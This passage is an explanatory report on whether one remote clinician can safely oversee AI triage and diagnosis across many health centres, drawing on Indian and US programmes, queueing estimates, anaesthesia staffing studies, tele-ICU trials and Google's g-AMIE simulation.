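# Can one clinician safely supervise AI-driven care across many remote health centres?

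## One doctor supervising AI at many health centres

Many health services have too few doctors, and the shortage is often worst far from the big hospitals. Patients there may go first to a health centre, a small primary-care site where nurses or community health workers see people and no doctor works on the premises. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do part of a doctor's work at these centres. They question patients about their symptoms, read X-rays and photographs of the eye, sort people by urgency (triage) and suggest diagnoses and treatments. Some officials and companies therefore want to use these systems in places that lack doctors, with doctors supervising remotely. In the most extreme version, one doctor, the supervising clinician, would be in charge of AI-driven care at a whole network of centres and would never be in the room with a patient.

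### A patient's path

Suppose a man who has coughed for three weeks walks into a health centre. A nurse takes his temperature and blood pressure, then types his answers into a tablet or hands him the tablet so that the AI can question him directly. If the centre has an X-ray machine, the AI also reads his X-ray. It then recommends sending him home with advice, treating him with medicines the centre has in stock, or referring him to a hospital. All of this can happen without a doctor. The supervising clinician might review the case before the nurse acts on the recommendation, only if the case is flagged as worrying, or a week later in a list of finished cases.

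India already uses most of the parts this approach needs. At the end of October 2025 it had 180,906 Ayushman Arogya Mandirs, government primary-care centres, which had delivered 411.4 million teleconsultations, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Update on Ayushman Arogya Mandir (AAMs)* (2025). The national telemedicine platform, eSanjeevani, includes an AI tool. According to Wadhwani AI, the Indian institute that developed it, the tool organises the patient's information and suggests possible diagnoses and treatments to the remote doctor. In the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Indian government counted 282 million consultations with this support between April 2023 and November 2025, but only 12 million in which a diagnosis recommended by the AI helped the patient. That is about 4 per cent, so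 the larger number mostly measures use of the platform, and neither number measures how often the suggestions were right.

On eSanjeevani, a doctor takes part in every consultation. In India's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, AI grades the images before a specialist sees them. Staff without specialist training photograph the retina, and the software grades the pictures and moves urgent patients to the front of the specialists' queue. The government reports that the programme has reached 7,100 patients at 38 facilities so far.

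India's roughly 1.02 million ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), community health workers who each serve about 1,000 people, carry other tools. According to CNA's *From coughs to X-rays*, ASHAs in Andhra Pradesh have asked villagers to cough into a phone so that an app called Swaasa can pick out people to test for tuberculosis. Elsewhere, another tool estimates a newborn's weight from a 30-second video. In Goa, X-rays from smaller government centres used to wait seven to ten days for a reading at a larger hospital. Software from Qure.ai now flags suspicious films within minutes, and a patient navigator guides each flagged patient through specialist review and further scans. Govind Desai, a chest physician there, told CNA that a process that used to take three to four weeks now takes three to four days.

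These accounts come from people who run or sell the tools, and they have no comparison group. Still, Sagar Sen of Qure.ai acknowledged, against his own commercial interest, that an algorithm that generates more findings than the health system can handle creates another bottleneck. In Goa, the company had a navigator and working specialists to support the software. A network with a single supervising clinician would have to send its difficult findings to that one person.

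### The American proposal

The United States has put the most money behind the general idea. Its Rural Health Transformation Program will give states $50 billion over fiscal years 2026 to 2030. *Transforming Rural Healthcare in America*, from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the large public insurance schemes, lists remote monitoring, robotics and AI among the technologies that the money may support. In February 2026 the head of CMS, the physician Mehmet Oz, said that "AI-based avatars" were the best way to help some rural communities, according to NPR's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026). These digital figures would talk with patients and conduct basic medical interviews. Oz also said that AI could multiply the reach of doctors fivefold or more without burning them out.

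Oz's proposal keeps doctors involved. In a long extract of his speech published by a hostile political blog, Crooks and Liars' *Dr. Oz Forces Rural Americans To Use AI-based Avatars For Healthcare* (2026), he says the avatar would do the intake and alert the doctor to whom it reports, and that "there will always be a doctor". CMS told NPR that it supports AI tools under clinical oversight, as a way to extend licensed clinicians, but left open how much oversight that means. Another of Oz's examples suggests that there could be little. For ultrasound scans of pregnant women, he imagined a robot and a stream of "digitized insights", and said that he would not have to see the image himself, only to know that it was good enough to rule out a problem. A doctor who doesn't see the image cannot check the conclusion drawn from it. NPR cited no study for the fivefold figure, and Oz has offered no full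 plan for implementing the idea.

Carrie Henning-Smith, who co-directs the Rural Health Research Center at the University of Minnesota, told NPR that making an avatar a patient's first and only provider would remove trust and continuity, that rural people should not be "guinea pigs", and that poor broadband could stop the systems from working. Mark Holmes, who directs a health services research centre at the University of North Carolina, was more favourable to the technology in WXXI News' *The Trump administration's fix for the crisis in rural healthcare?* (2026), but he warned that models trained on patients of urban academic hospitals may work less well where resources and medical practice differ, which bears directly on safety.

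Supporters reply that some care is better than none, and the dispute is largely about what care patients would otherwise get. A modest AI system may still be an improvement where the alternative is a two-hour drive that many patients will not make, but it may be a loss where it makes a visiting doctor's post easy to cut. Oz's claim does not show which of these situations applies, and there is too little evidence to help much. KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* cites an academic review that found only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural healthcare from 2010 to April 2025, few of which looked at outcomes.

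States are going ahead regardless. Some told CMS they want AI to suggest diagnoses to clinicians, and Mississippi wants algorithms to guide emergency medics in triage and treatment. A lawmaker quoted in GovTech's *Do Alaska Rural Health Transformation Funds Point to AI?* (2026) says the programme's design "is almost directing us to AI". CMS has no AI-specific reporting requirements, so the programme may spend a great deal without producing the missing evidence.

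### Care Connect: a team of doctors

Care Connect, the closest large American service to the one-doctor idea, differs in that a doctor sees each patient by video. Mass General Brigham, the biggest hospital chain in Massachusetts, launched it with the company K Health in September 2025, when about 15,000 of the chain's patients had lost their primary care doctor. KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* follows one of them, Tammy MacDonald, whom ten practices had turned away. She spent about ten minutes typing answers to an AI agent. The AI sends the doctor a summary, a suggested diagnosis and a treatment plan before the video visit. MacDonald got her appointment within a day or two.

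Twelve doctors did this work, logging in from around the country to cover all hours, and in mid-December 2025 each was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day. If all twelve worked on the same day, they saw 480 to 600 patients. The service excludes emergencies and anyone who needs a physical examination. Ron Walls, the chain's chief operating officer, called it "very much a live physician model" in Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI fix primary care?*, and the doctor who manages the service says that physicians still make all decisions about care. But when MacDonald booked travel vaccinations, she dealt only with the chatbot before she went to the clinic.

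Even with a doctor in almost every visit, some other doctors have doubts. Andrew Warren, a physician at Mass General Brigham, asked on CBS News, "Who's doing the oversight for this?" Steven Lin, chief of primary care at Stanford, would restrict the tool to urgent but simple complaints such as rashes and urinary infections. Researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital that also works with K Health, compared several hundred of the AI's recommendations with physicians' recommendations. The AI was slightly better at spotting critical warning signs, while the physicians were better at adjusting the treatment as they talked with the patient. The study was small, and K Health paid for it. The physicians' advantage matters most for remote supervision, because a doctor who only reads the AI's summary never talks with the patient.

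Tampa General Hospital in Florida plans to open the newest service of this type with K Health in early 2027. A dedicated group of physicians will again hold the visits after the AI takes the history, according to Shryock (2026), in *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps*. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *AI is coming for primary care*, reports much bolder industry predictions that AI will let primary care doctors manage more patients, or replace them. Care Connect is evidence that AI can handle intake for a busy team, but it cannot show what happens when doctors stop meeting the patients.

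### What the supervising clinician sees

"Clinical oversight" can mean at least four different things.

Under live monitoring, the doctor watches care as it happens and can step in. The doctor's screen shows vital signs, AI conversations or alarms from many places at once, so the doctor sees a little of each patient's care. The clearest example is intensive care, where the Indian company Cloudphysician connects remote units to a command centre for round-the-clock monitoring. The government says it has served 130,000 patients in 280 hospitals.

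Under prior approval, no AI recommendation reaches the patient until the doctor has authorised it. The doctor sees every case, usually through the AI's summary, and the patient waits for the answer. In Care Connect and eSanjeevani, the doctor also speaks with the patient.

Under review by exception, the doctor sees only the minority of cases that the AI, a fixed rule or a local worker escalates, meaning passes on to the doctor. Holmes gave the example of a man with heart failure who weighs himself at home every morning. An algorithm alerts his physician if he has gained a couple of pounds in a few days. *When the Algorithm Starts Seeing the Patient First* (Wang, 2026) describes Chinese platforms where AI versions of named senior doctors answer routine questions and escalate complex cases to humans. If the software wrongly treats a case as routine, the doctor has no reason to look at it.

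Retrospective audit means checking all decisions, or a sample of them, after the centres have carried them out. The doctor can see the full record and perhaps how the patient fared. The audit comes too late to help that patient, but it may protect later ones. A real service would probably combine several forms of supervision, such as review by exception during the day and a weekly sample audit.

### Measuring whether the AI flags the right patients

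Review by exception depends on how well the AI separates patients who need a doctor from those who do not. Sensitivity, under-triage and specificity measure this. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, and the AI flags 90 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of seriously ill patients it flags, is 90 per cent. The other ten are under-triaged, meaning the AI has rated them as less urgent than they are, and no one escalates them. If the AI also flags 90 of the 900 patients who are not seriously ill, those are false alarms, and its specificity, the share of these patients it does not flag, is 90 per cent.

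The doctor receives 180 alerts, and half of them are correct, so the positive predictive value is 50 per cent. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients are seriously ill, the same AI catches nine of them and raises 99 false alarms among the other 990. Only nine of the 108 alerts, or about 8 per cent, are then correct, although the AI's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The second case is more realistic because serious illness is uncommon among people who walk into a primary-care site.

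The measures also assess different things. Connecticut, one of the few states that will require outcome data on its rural AI, plans to track how often patient-monitoring devices trigger accurate alerts. That is close to positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and it would not identify patients for whom no alert sounded.

### A network of twenty centres and five conditions

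In an invented example, one clinician working an eight-hour day (480 minutes) supervises 20 health centres that each see 40 patients a day, or 800 patients in all. Forty patients per centre is a reasonable figure, since one Care Connect doctor sees that many in a day. The total is well above Oz's claim, since a fivefold gain on the Care Connect pace would give one doctor 200 to 250 patients a day.

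The claim that this one doctor is enough has five parts, and each could be false while the others are true.

1. The doctor has time. The reviewing, answering and intervening that fall on the doctor, together the oversight load, fit into the 480 minutes, and urgent calls from different centres do not collide too often for one person to handle.
2. The doctor notices errors on review. Faced with a wrong recommendation, the doctor recognises it and resists automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice over contrary evidence.
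3. The cases that matter reach the doctor. The AI, the rules and the local staff escalate the patients who are in danger, without so many false alarms that alert fatigue sets in and the doctor responds less and less to any of them.
4. The doctor learns of failures that no single case reveals. If a software update makes the AI slightly worse at reading children's X-rays, each reading may look plausible by itself while patients at all 20 centres come to harm.
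5. The doctor can act and answer for the outcome. He or she can overrule the AI, switch it off at a centre and get a patient to hospital, and it is clear who bears liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm.

Wang, a practising physician, draws on the Chinese experience to argue for part of this list. In her view, a doctor's involvement amounts to oversight only if the doctor has the time to challenge the AI's output, the information to do it well and the power to overrule it. She adds that these are hard to secure in health systems facing staff shortages and rising demand, the pressures AI is supposed to relieve. The doctor must also be able to recognise an error, because a doctor with ample time, the complete record and full authority can still agree with a wrong diagnosis.

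## How many patients and centres one doctor can cover

Oversight load can be measured by the total minutes of work per day and by the number of demands that arrive at the same moment. A network can have a manageable daily total and still fail. If two patients collapse at ten in the morning, the doctor cannot help both at once, even with three free hours that afternoon.

### Reviewing all 800 cases

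If the doctor in the example network reviews all 800 cases in a 480-minute day, each gets 36 seconds, with no time left for lunch, phone calls or notes. A Care Connect doctor who sees 40 to 50 patients in an eight-hour day has about ten to twelve minutes for each, and Oz's fivefold gain would cut that to about two. In 36 seconds a doctor can open the record of the man with the three-week cough, read the AI's recommendation and approve it, but doesn't have time to look at the X-ray as well or consider what the AI didn't ask him.

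Assuming each case takes five minutes, one doctor could review 96 patients a day, which is the work of two or three centres. The actual time depends on how much of the record the doctor has to read.

### Reviewing only the escalated cases

Under review by exception, the doctor's workload depends on the share of patients escalated. If 5 per cent of the 800 patients are escalated and each takes five minutes, the doctor works 200 minutes, or 42 per cent of the day. At 10 per cent, the doctor works 400 minutes, or 83 per cent of the day. Both workloads fit into the 480-minute day, but doubling the workload far more than doubles the patients' waits.

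The simplest way to estimate the wait is to treat the doctor as a single-server queue, like a shop with one till. Call the average time per case S and the share of the day that the doctor is busy ρ (the Greek letter rho). A new case then finds, on average, ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) cases ahead of it, counting the one on the doctor's screen. Each of those takes S minutes on average, which gives:

average wait = S × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

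At a 5 per cent escalation rate, a new case has on average 0.7 cases ahead of it and waits about four minutes. At 10 per cent, it has five cases ahead of it and waits 25 minutes. Doubling the doctor's work makes the wait seven times as long because the doctor's slack, 1 − ρ, shrinks from 58 per cent of the day to 17 per cent.

| Share escalated | Cases per day | Doctor's work | Share of day busy | Average wait |
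| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40 | 200 min | 42% | about 4 min |
| 8% | 64 | 320 min | 67% | 10 min |
| 10% | 80 | 400 min | 83% | 25 min |
| 11% | 88 | 440 min | 92% | 55 min |
| 12% | 96 | 480 min | 100% | grows without limit |

The bottom rows matter most in practice. A software update that made the AI slightly more cautious, escalating 11 patients in a hundred instead of eight, would raise the average wait from ten minutes to nearly an hour. Longer reviews have a similar effect. At eight minutes per case, the network with 5 per cent escalation has a wait of 16 minutes, while the one with 10 per cent gives the doctor 640 minutes of work in a 480-minute day.

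A referral rate of 10 or 11 per cent is quite possible. The AI in the earlier example, with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, flagged 108 of 1,000 patients when only ten were seriously ill. At that rate, the network would send its doctor about 86 cases a day, the doctor would be busy 90 per cent of the time, and the average wait would be 45 minutes. About seven of the 86 patients would be seriously ill, and they would wait in the same queue as the other 79.

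Some patients also wait much longer than the average. In the same model, with 10 per cent escalated, about half the escalated patients wait more than 15 minutes, and 11 per cent, or nine patients a day, wait more than an hour. With 5 per cent escalated, only about 7 per cent wait more than 15 minutes.

A health service could instead choose the average wait it will accept and use the formula to work out how many cases a doctor can take. For an average wait of no more than ten minutes, the doctor can be busy for at most two-thirds of the day, which means 64 cases. That allows 32 centres if they escalate 5 per cent of patients, and 16 if they escalate 10 per cent. The service therefore cannot set a meaningful number of centres per doctor until it has measured the escalation rate and the time per case.

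The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, independently of one another and at the same average rate all day. The doctor takes them in order of arrival, and no patient gives up and goes home. Review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The formula also assumes that the queue has been running long enough for the average wait to settle. This overestimates the wait at the heavier load, because the average takes some hours to reach 25 minutes when the doctor starts each morning with no cases waiting.

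Kingman's formula, a standard approximation, allows for different amounts of variation. It multiplies the wait by (a² + s²) ÷ 2, where a measures how uneven the gaps between arrivals are and s how uneven the review times are, each calculated as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Both equal 1 in the simple model, so the multiplier is 1. If every review took exactly five minutes, s would be zero and the wait would halve. If arrivals came in bursts and a rose to 2, the multiplier would be 2.5. The 25-minute wait would become more than an hour, and the four-minute wait about nine minutes.

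The doctor could also take the most urgent cases first. This can protect the sickest patients if the AI or the nurse has ranked everyone correctly, but the average wait stays about the same because less urgent patients wait longer.

### Busy mornings and simultaneous emergencies

Clinics are rarely equally busy all day. Suppose half the patients arrive in the first two hours. With 5 per cent escalated, the doctor gets 100 minutes of work in those 120 minutes and is therefore 83 per cent busy, even if the load looks light over the whole day. With 10 per cent escalated, the doctor gets 200 minutes of work in the same two hours. If the centres open at eight, the doctor is 80 minutes behind by ten and does not catch up until about one in the afternoon.

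Emergencies are harder to cover because they take longer than five minutes and the doctor often cannot leave one once it has started. Suppose each centre has one emergency every ten working days that occupies the doctor for 30 minutes, such as talking a nurse through a child's seizure. Twenty centres then produce two a day on average, which take up one hour, or an eighth of the day. If the emergencies happen at random times, two of them overlap on about 19 per cent of days, or nearly once a week. With 40 centres, emergencies still take up only a quarter of the day, but two overlap on about half of all days. At 10 per cent escalation in the 20-centre network, about five new routine cases also join the queue during every half-hour emergency.

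Two doctors who share their centres can respond faster than two who each cover their own. If 10 per cent of cases are escalated, two doctors covering 40 centres together are each busy 83 per cent of the time, the same as one doctor covering 20. The average wait falls from 25 minutes to about 11, because a case waits only when both doctors are occupied. The second doctor can also take an emergency that arises while the first is handling another.

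### Fan-out: estimates from robot operators

Engineers have worked on a similar problem for more than twenty years, namely how many robots one person can control. They call the answer fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich (2003) and defines it with two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Then:

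fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is ten, meaning one operator can run ten robots by attending to the other nine while the first works.

In the example network with 10 per cent escalated, each centre sends the doctor four cases a day, or one every 120 minutes. If each case takes five minutes, the neglect time is 115 minutes and the fan-out is 24 centres. With 5 per cent escalated, the fan-out is 48. But at either number the doctor would be busy every minute of the day and, under the queue formula, waits would grow without limit, so a safe number of centres has to be well below the fan-out.

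The basic formula also leaves out the time an operator loses switching between robots. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones through a mixed-reality display, the researchers counted the time needed to regain awareness of the situation as part of the interaction. A manual takeover lasted about 33 seconds, and they added five seconds for the pilot to work out what was happening. They estimated that a drone needed some kind of attention about every 263 seconds, and used the fan-out calculation to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for their tests.

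A doctor would probably need more than five seconds to put one patient out of mind, read another's history and remember which medicines that centre stocks. If this takes one minute per case, the work in the 10 per cent network rises from 400 minutes to 480, the entire working day. If it takes two minutes, one doctor can cover only 17 of the network's 20 centres.

The number of robots one person can manage, called the fan-out, varies a great deal between studies. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator commanded between eight and twelve robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task in which Olsen and Wood found that the gains from adding robots levelled off at about eight. They suspected that this number depended heavily on the task. *Plan or not* (2014), in which people worked with a remote robot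 in a simulated search and rescue, seems to support them. The fan-out was 1.66 when the robot could not plan for itself and 2.30 when it could, so one person could manage only about two robots even with the better automation.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning paper, offers health networks a useful warning about relying on average workload. It estimates how busy one operator would be with ten robots by timing a single robot on each of four manipulation tasks and multiplying by ten. The operator would be busy 8.5 per cent of the time on the easiest task to supervise and 30.8 per cent on the hardest. The paper notes that these averages do not show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long robots could wait for help. It proposes pausing the robot that needs help while the others carry on.

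Patients fit the model poorly for several reasons. Nobody can pause a patient with chest pain. Engineers can measure a robot's neglect time by leaving it alone and seeing when it goes wrong, but a patient's can be anything from minutes to weeks, and the purpose of the consultation is to find out which. A stuck robot is also usually easy to spot, while a patient whom the AI has wrongly reassured leaves the health centre looking much like everyone else.

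If the AI misses more sick patients, it escalates fewer cases and consults the doctor less often. The calculated fan-out then goes up, so a network could appear able to support more centres because its AI had become worse. Any count of centres per doctor should therefore be reported with a measure of under-triage.

### Anaesthetists who cover several operations

The closest studies of this kind of supervision come from anaesthesia. In many American hospitals, a physician anaesthesiologist oversees nurse anaesthetists or trainees in two or more operating rooms at once. The physician has to be present at critical moments, such as putting a patient to sleep and waking them up. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, used a year of records from a large Philadelphia hospital to find out how often those moments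 overlap.

Researchers used 15,656 records from 24 operating rooms to count, for each minute of the day, the rooms with a critical moment under way. Critical moments included planned steps and dangerous changes, such as low blood oxygen lasting two minutes. They defined a supervision lapse as at least five minutes with more critical moments than anaesthesiologists to attend them. There would have been at least one lapse on 35 per cent of days with one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99 per cent of days with one for every three.

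Nearly all the peaks came at or before 8 a.m., when most of the day's first operations began together. When Epstein and Dexter left out the critical moments up to that hour, as if the hospital had staggered its starts or brought in extra doctors, the share of days with lapses at one to three fell from 99 per cent to 14 per cent. Adding lunch and rest breaks raised it to 62 per cent. At one to two, lapses almost disappeared.

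The comparison is too favourable to a single supervising clinician in one respect. Epstein and Dexter assumed that any free anaesthesiologist could step into any room, so at a ratio of one to two the hospital had 12 doctors who could cover for each other. The doctor in charge of 20 health centres has no such cover. An earlier French simulation, which Epstein and Dexter set out to check with real data, found that one unassigned "floater" greatly reduced the risk of a lapse, and that larger groups of operating rooms had a lower risk at the same ratio.

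In other ways anaesthesia is the harder case, because every patient is unconscious or nearly so and a delay of minutes can matter. But planned steps made up more than 80 per cent of the critical minutes, and a lapse in those mostly means that an operation starts late. Some of the researchers' own colleagues thought that an anaesthesiologist need not be in the room for a simple case with an experienced nurse anaesthetist. Cohen, Cohen and colleagues, writing for the American Society of Anesthesiologists, went further in a letter titled *Flawed Model Misrepresents the Impact of Anesthesiologists to Patient Safety* (2012), which described limits in the study's method. The critics had a point about safety, since Epstein and Dexter counted absences and did not measure patient outcomes.

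A decade later, Burns and colleagues (2022) examined patient outcomes in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*. They used records of major inpatient operations, excluding heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. From the times at which anaesthesiologists signed in and out, they calculated the average number of overlapping operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering. They then matched patients on their own characteristics, their operations and their hospitals, and analysed 578,815 of them in four groups based on that average. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication, including heart, lung and bleeding problems.

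Among patients whose anaesthesiologist covered more than one and up to two operations at once, 5.06 per cent died or had a major complication. The rate was 5.25 per cent with more than two and up to three operations, and 5.75 per cent with more than three and up to four. The evidence of higher risk is stronger for the last group. Its adjusted odds were 15 per cent higher than the first group's (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 21 per cent), while the middle group's were 4 per cent higher (1 to 8 per cent). The last group had about one more death or major complication for every 145 patients than the first.

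This was an observational study, so some unrecorded difference between the groups may explain part of the result. For example, hospitals that stretch their anaesthesiologists may also be short of other resources. Sachin Kheterpal, a co-author, acknowledged in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that more research is needed to replicate the findings. However, matching makes it unlikely that the result arose simply because the busiest anaesthesiologists had the sickest patients, and the rise from group to group is what we would expect if overlap caused harm.

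These ratios do not carry over directly to health centres. A patient with a sore throat needs much less watching than a patient under anaesthetic, so a limit of three or four operations is little guide to whether 20 centres are too many. But risk in anaesthesia rose as overlap grew, even though a trained professional stays with each patient throughout and the supervisor is usually a short walk away. Burns and colleagues needed several hundred thousand patients to detect a difference of less than one percentage point in an outcome that affected one patient in twenty. Serious harm is much rarer among people who walk into a health centre, so a single network would struggle to notice a similar increase in its own records.

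### Legal and professional limits

Anaesthesia already has limits on supervision. According to Epstein and Dexter, the American body that accredits medical training did not allow an anaesthesiologist to supervise more than two trainees at once, although the limit did not apply to nurse anaesthetists. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, sets no number in the rule they quote, but it pays only if the anaesthesiologist personally takes part in the most demanding steps, including induction and emergence. That also limits the ratio, since one person cannot take part in two inductions at once.

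Some American states limit the number of other professionals a physician may supervise. A 2013 Texas law allowed a physician to delegate prescribing to at most seven full-time nurse practitioners or physician assistants, but it exempted practices that serve medically underserved populations. The exemption makes sense if the alternative is no care, but it also removes the limit in the places where an AI network is most likely to open.

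Little evidence supports such numbers. Burns and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, no one had examined how overlapping anaesthesiologist responsibilities affect patients' outcomes, so earlier limits cannot have rested on that kind of study. Their results make the two-trainee limit look sensible, but Epstein and Dexter found a lapse on one day in three at that ratio. A legislature that wanted to cap the number of health centres per doctor would have even less evidence, and it would also have to decide what to count. A nurse practitioner can see only so many patients in a day, so a limit on nurse practitioners indirectly limits patients. An AI system has no such ceiling, and a limit on the number of centres would not stop each centre from doubling its volume.

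### Remote intensive care

Remote intensive care, or tele-ICU, is closer to the proposed arrangement in one way, because the specialist works remotely through cameras and shared records. Adriano Pereira and colleagues ran TELESCOPE, a randomised trial in 30 intensive care units in Brazilian public hospitals, and published it in JAMA in 2024. According to Critical Care Reviews, the trial randomly assigned 15 units to usual care and 15 to a programme in which a remote intensive-care specialist led a round with the local team every weekday. The programme also included 19 treatment protocols and monthly meetings about the unit's performance.

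The researchers had hoped remote rounds would shorten patients' stays by a day and a half. Among 15,230 patients, the average stay was 8.1 days in the units with remote rounds and 7.1 days in the others. After adjustment, stays were 8 per cent longer with remote rounds, but the confidence interval ran from 5 per cent shorter to 24 per cent longer, so the trial showed no clear effect. Hospital death rates were also similar, at 41.6 per cent with remote rounds and 40.2 per cent without.

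The specialists made almost 152,000 recommendations, nearly five per remote visit, and the local teams accepted 74 per cent of them. But the visits took place on only 68 per cent of eligible patient-days, which excluded weekends. Most patients also arrived after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which strained every unit in the trial. In ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024), Pereira said that the problem seemed more complex than connecting a remote physician to a local team every day. He pointed to the work of nurses, therapists and pharmacists and to unit management, and said that some units may have lacked the staff or equipment to benefit.

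His explanation applies more strongly to a health centre. All the Brazilian units had physicians and nurses on site, so the remote specialist supported a doctor. In the one-doctor network, the remote clinician replaces the on-site doctor, and a nurse or community health worker carries out the advice with fewer medicines and machines. TELESCOPE therefore tested an easier arrangement. Its results do not support the idea that good remote advice is enough to improve outcomes, but they do not show that remote supervision is dangerous either.

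Earlier studies of remote intensive care have had mixed results. Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025), in *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, reviewed 26 of them, with about 2.2 million patients, and found the differences too large to combine the results into one estimate. A 2011 study by Lilly and colleagues found that the odds of dying in intensive care were 63 per cent lower after a remote programme started, and a much larger one from 2014, with 118,990 patients, found a 26 per cent lower risk of death. Thomas and colleagues in 2009 and Nassar and colleagues in 2014 found no clear difference. A very large study by Kahn and colleagues in 2016 found that deaths within 90 days were about 4 per cent more common in hospitals with remote care.

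Most of this disagreement probably comes from how the studies were done. Eighteen of the 26 compared the same units before and after remote care began, so other changes in those years could have affected the results. The patients being compared may also differ. In a German trial that Marx and colleagues published in 2022, patients with remote care were more than twice as likely to die in intensive care. But sicker patients were more likely to receive the service, and the difference was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for age and severity. Pscheidl and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on deaths as very low, even for the randomised trials.

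New before-and-after studies still report benefits. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* links remote intensive care to lower mortality, fewer complications and lower costs among 26,684 patients in a Japanese hospital network. The analysis accounts for trends that were already under way, which makes it better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it has no randomised control group. The mix of units also changed, with one general unit's share of the patients falling from 67 to 52 per cent.

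None of these studies establishes how many units one specialist can cover. Pscheidl and colleagues looked for studies comparing one form of remote care with another, but all 26 they found compared remote care with its absence. A second Brazilian trial, described in *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, may start to fill this gap by comparing different ways of practising telemedicine in intensive care. The investigators suspect that the first trial may have failed because its model centred on the specialist physician. If they are right, more hours from a remote doctor would not have changed the result.

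### What companies claim

Companies that sell AI-assisted care say it lets each doctor look after more patients. When Akido announced a $60 million funding round in May 2025, it said its ScopeAI system enabled its clinicians to care for "dramatically more patients without compromising on quality". It also said that Americans need more than 3 billion doctor visits a year but only 825 million are available. On those figures, doctors would have to handle about 3.6 times as many visits to close the gap.

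By 2026 the company was describing itself as an "AI-native health system". According to Healthcare Innovation's *A growing Akido calls itself first AI native health system in US*, it was expanding ScopeAI across 100 clinics, along with virtual care and field medicine, and one million people in two states and New York City had access. That figure counts everyone who could use the service, including people who never visit. It works out to 10,000 people per clinic, but it doesn't show how many patients each doctor covers.

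Akido's claim could be true, but testing it would require the number of patients each doctor saw before and after ScopeAI, how long the doctor spent on each one, and how often patients came to harm compared with similar patients elsewhere. Akido gives none of these, only the phrase "dramatically more" in a funding announcement, where a company has an incentive to be vague. The figure of 40 to 50 patients a day at Care Connect is more specific, but it comes from a news report and has no comparison group.

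## Approving every AI recommendation before treatment

Under prior approval, the AI can question patients at any hour, but they hear its advice only after the supervising clinician has authorised it. Google ran the most detailed test of this approach so far, a simulation published in July 2025. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) adapted AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's experimental system for medical conversations. The adapted version, "guardrailed AMIE" (g-AMIE), interviews patients and leaves all advice to a doctor. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

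### How g-AMIE works

In a text chat, g-AMIE asks the patient about their complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history until it can list some possible diagnoses, then asks questions that help to tell them apart. When it is confident enough or reaches a turn limit, it summarises the conversation, asks whether it has missed anything and explains that a doctor will review the chat.

g-AMIE must not give individualised medical advice during the chat. The researchers define this as a patient-specific diagnosis, or a patient-specific recommendation of tests, treatment, referral or changes in habits. Worried patients ask for such advice, and an AI built to be helpful may give it, so a separate program, the guardrail agent, checks each reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains advice, the agent rewrites it, making up to three attempts. To test the agent, the researchers had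 three medical students label 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, and used the labels of the two who agreed most as the standard. The agent matched those labels about 96 per cent of the time. All three students agreed on only 80 per cent of the turns, so the line between information and advice is partly a matter of judgement.

After the chat, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements such as temperature), assessment (likely diagnoses, with reasons) and plan (what to do next). It writes the first two parts from the transcript, uses them to work out the other two, and then drafts a plain-language message to the patient.

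The doctor then opens the case on a review screen that the researchers designed with help from ten outpatient doctors. It shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and must either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Holding back all advice is risky if the patient needs help quickly. In one scenario, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. She did not mention vomit that looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach or gullet, until g-AMIE asked whether it had missed anything. g-AMIE replied that this could be significant, but it ended the chat by telling her to expect instructions by email. The reviewing doctor's message included an urgent camera examination of the stomach and told her to go to hospital at once if the vomiting came back or if she had bloody stools,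 severe pain or a fever. A delay of a few minutes in getting this message might not matter much, but a delay until the next morning could. A health centre using prior approval would need an exception that lets the AI or the nurse act on danger signs immediately.

### Sixty simulated patients

Actors played each of 60 invented patients three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant (both of whom see patients with varying degrees of supervision by doctors). The 20 doctors and 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. Half the scenarios involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently, and the other half did not.

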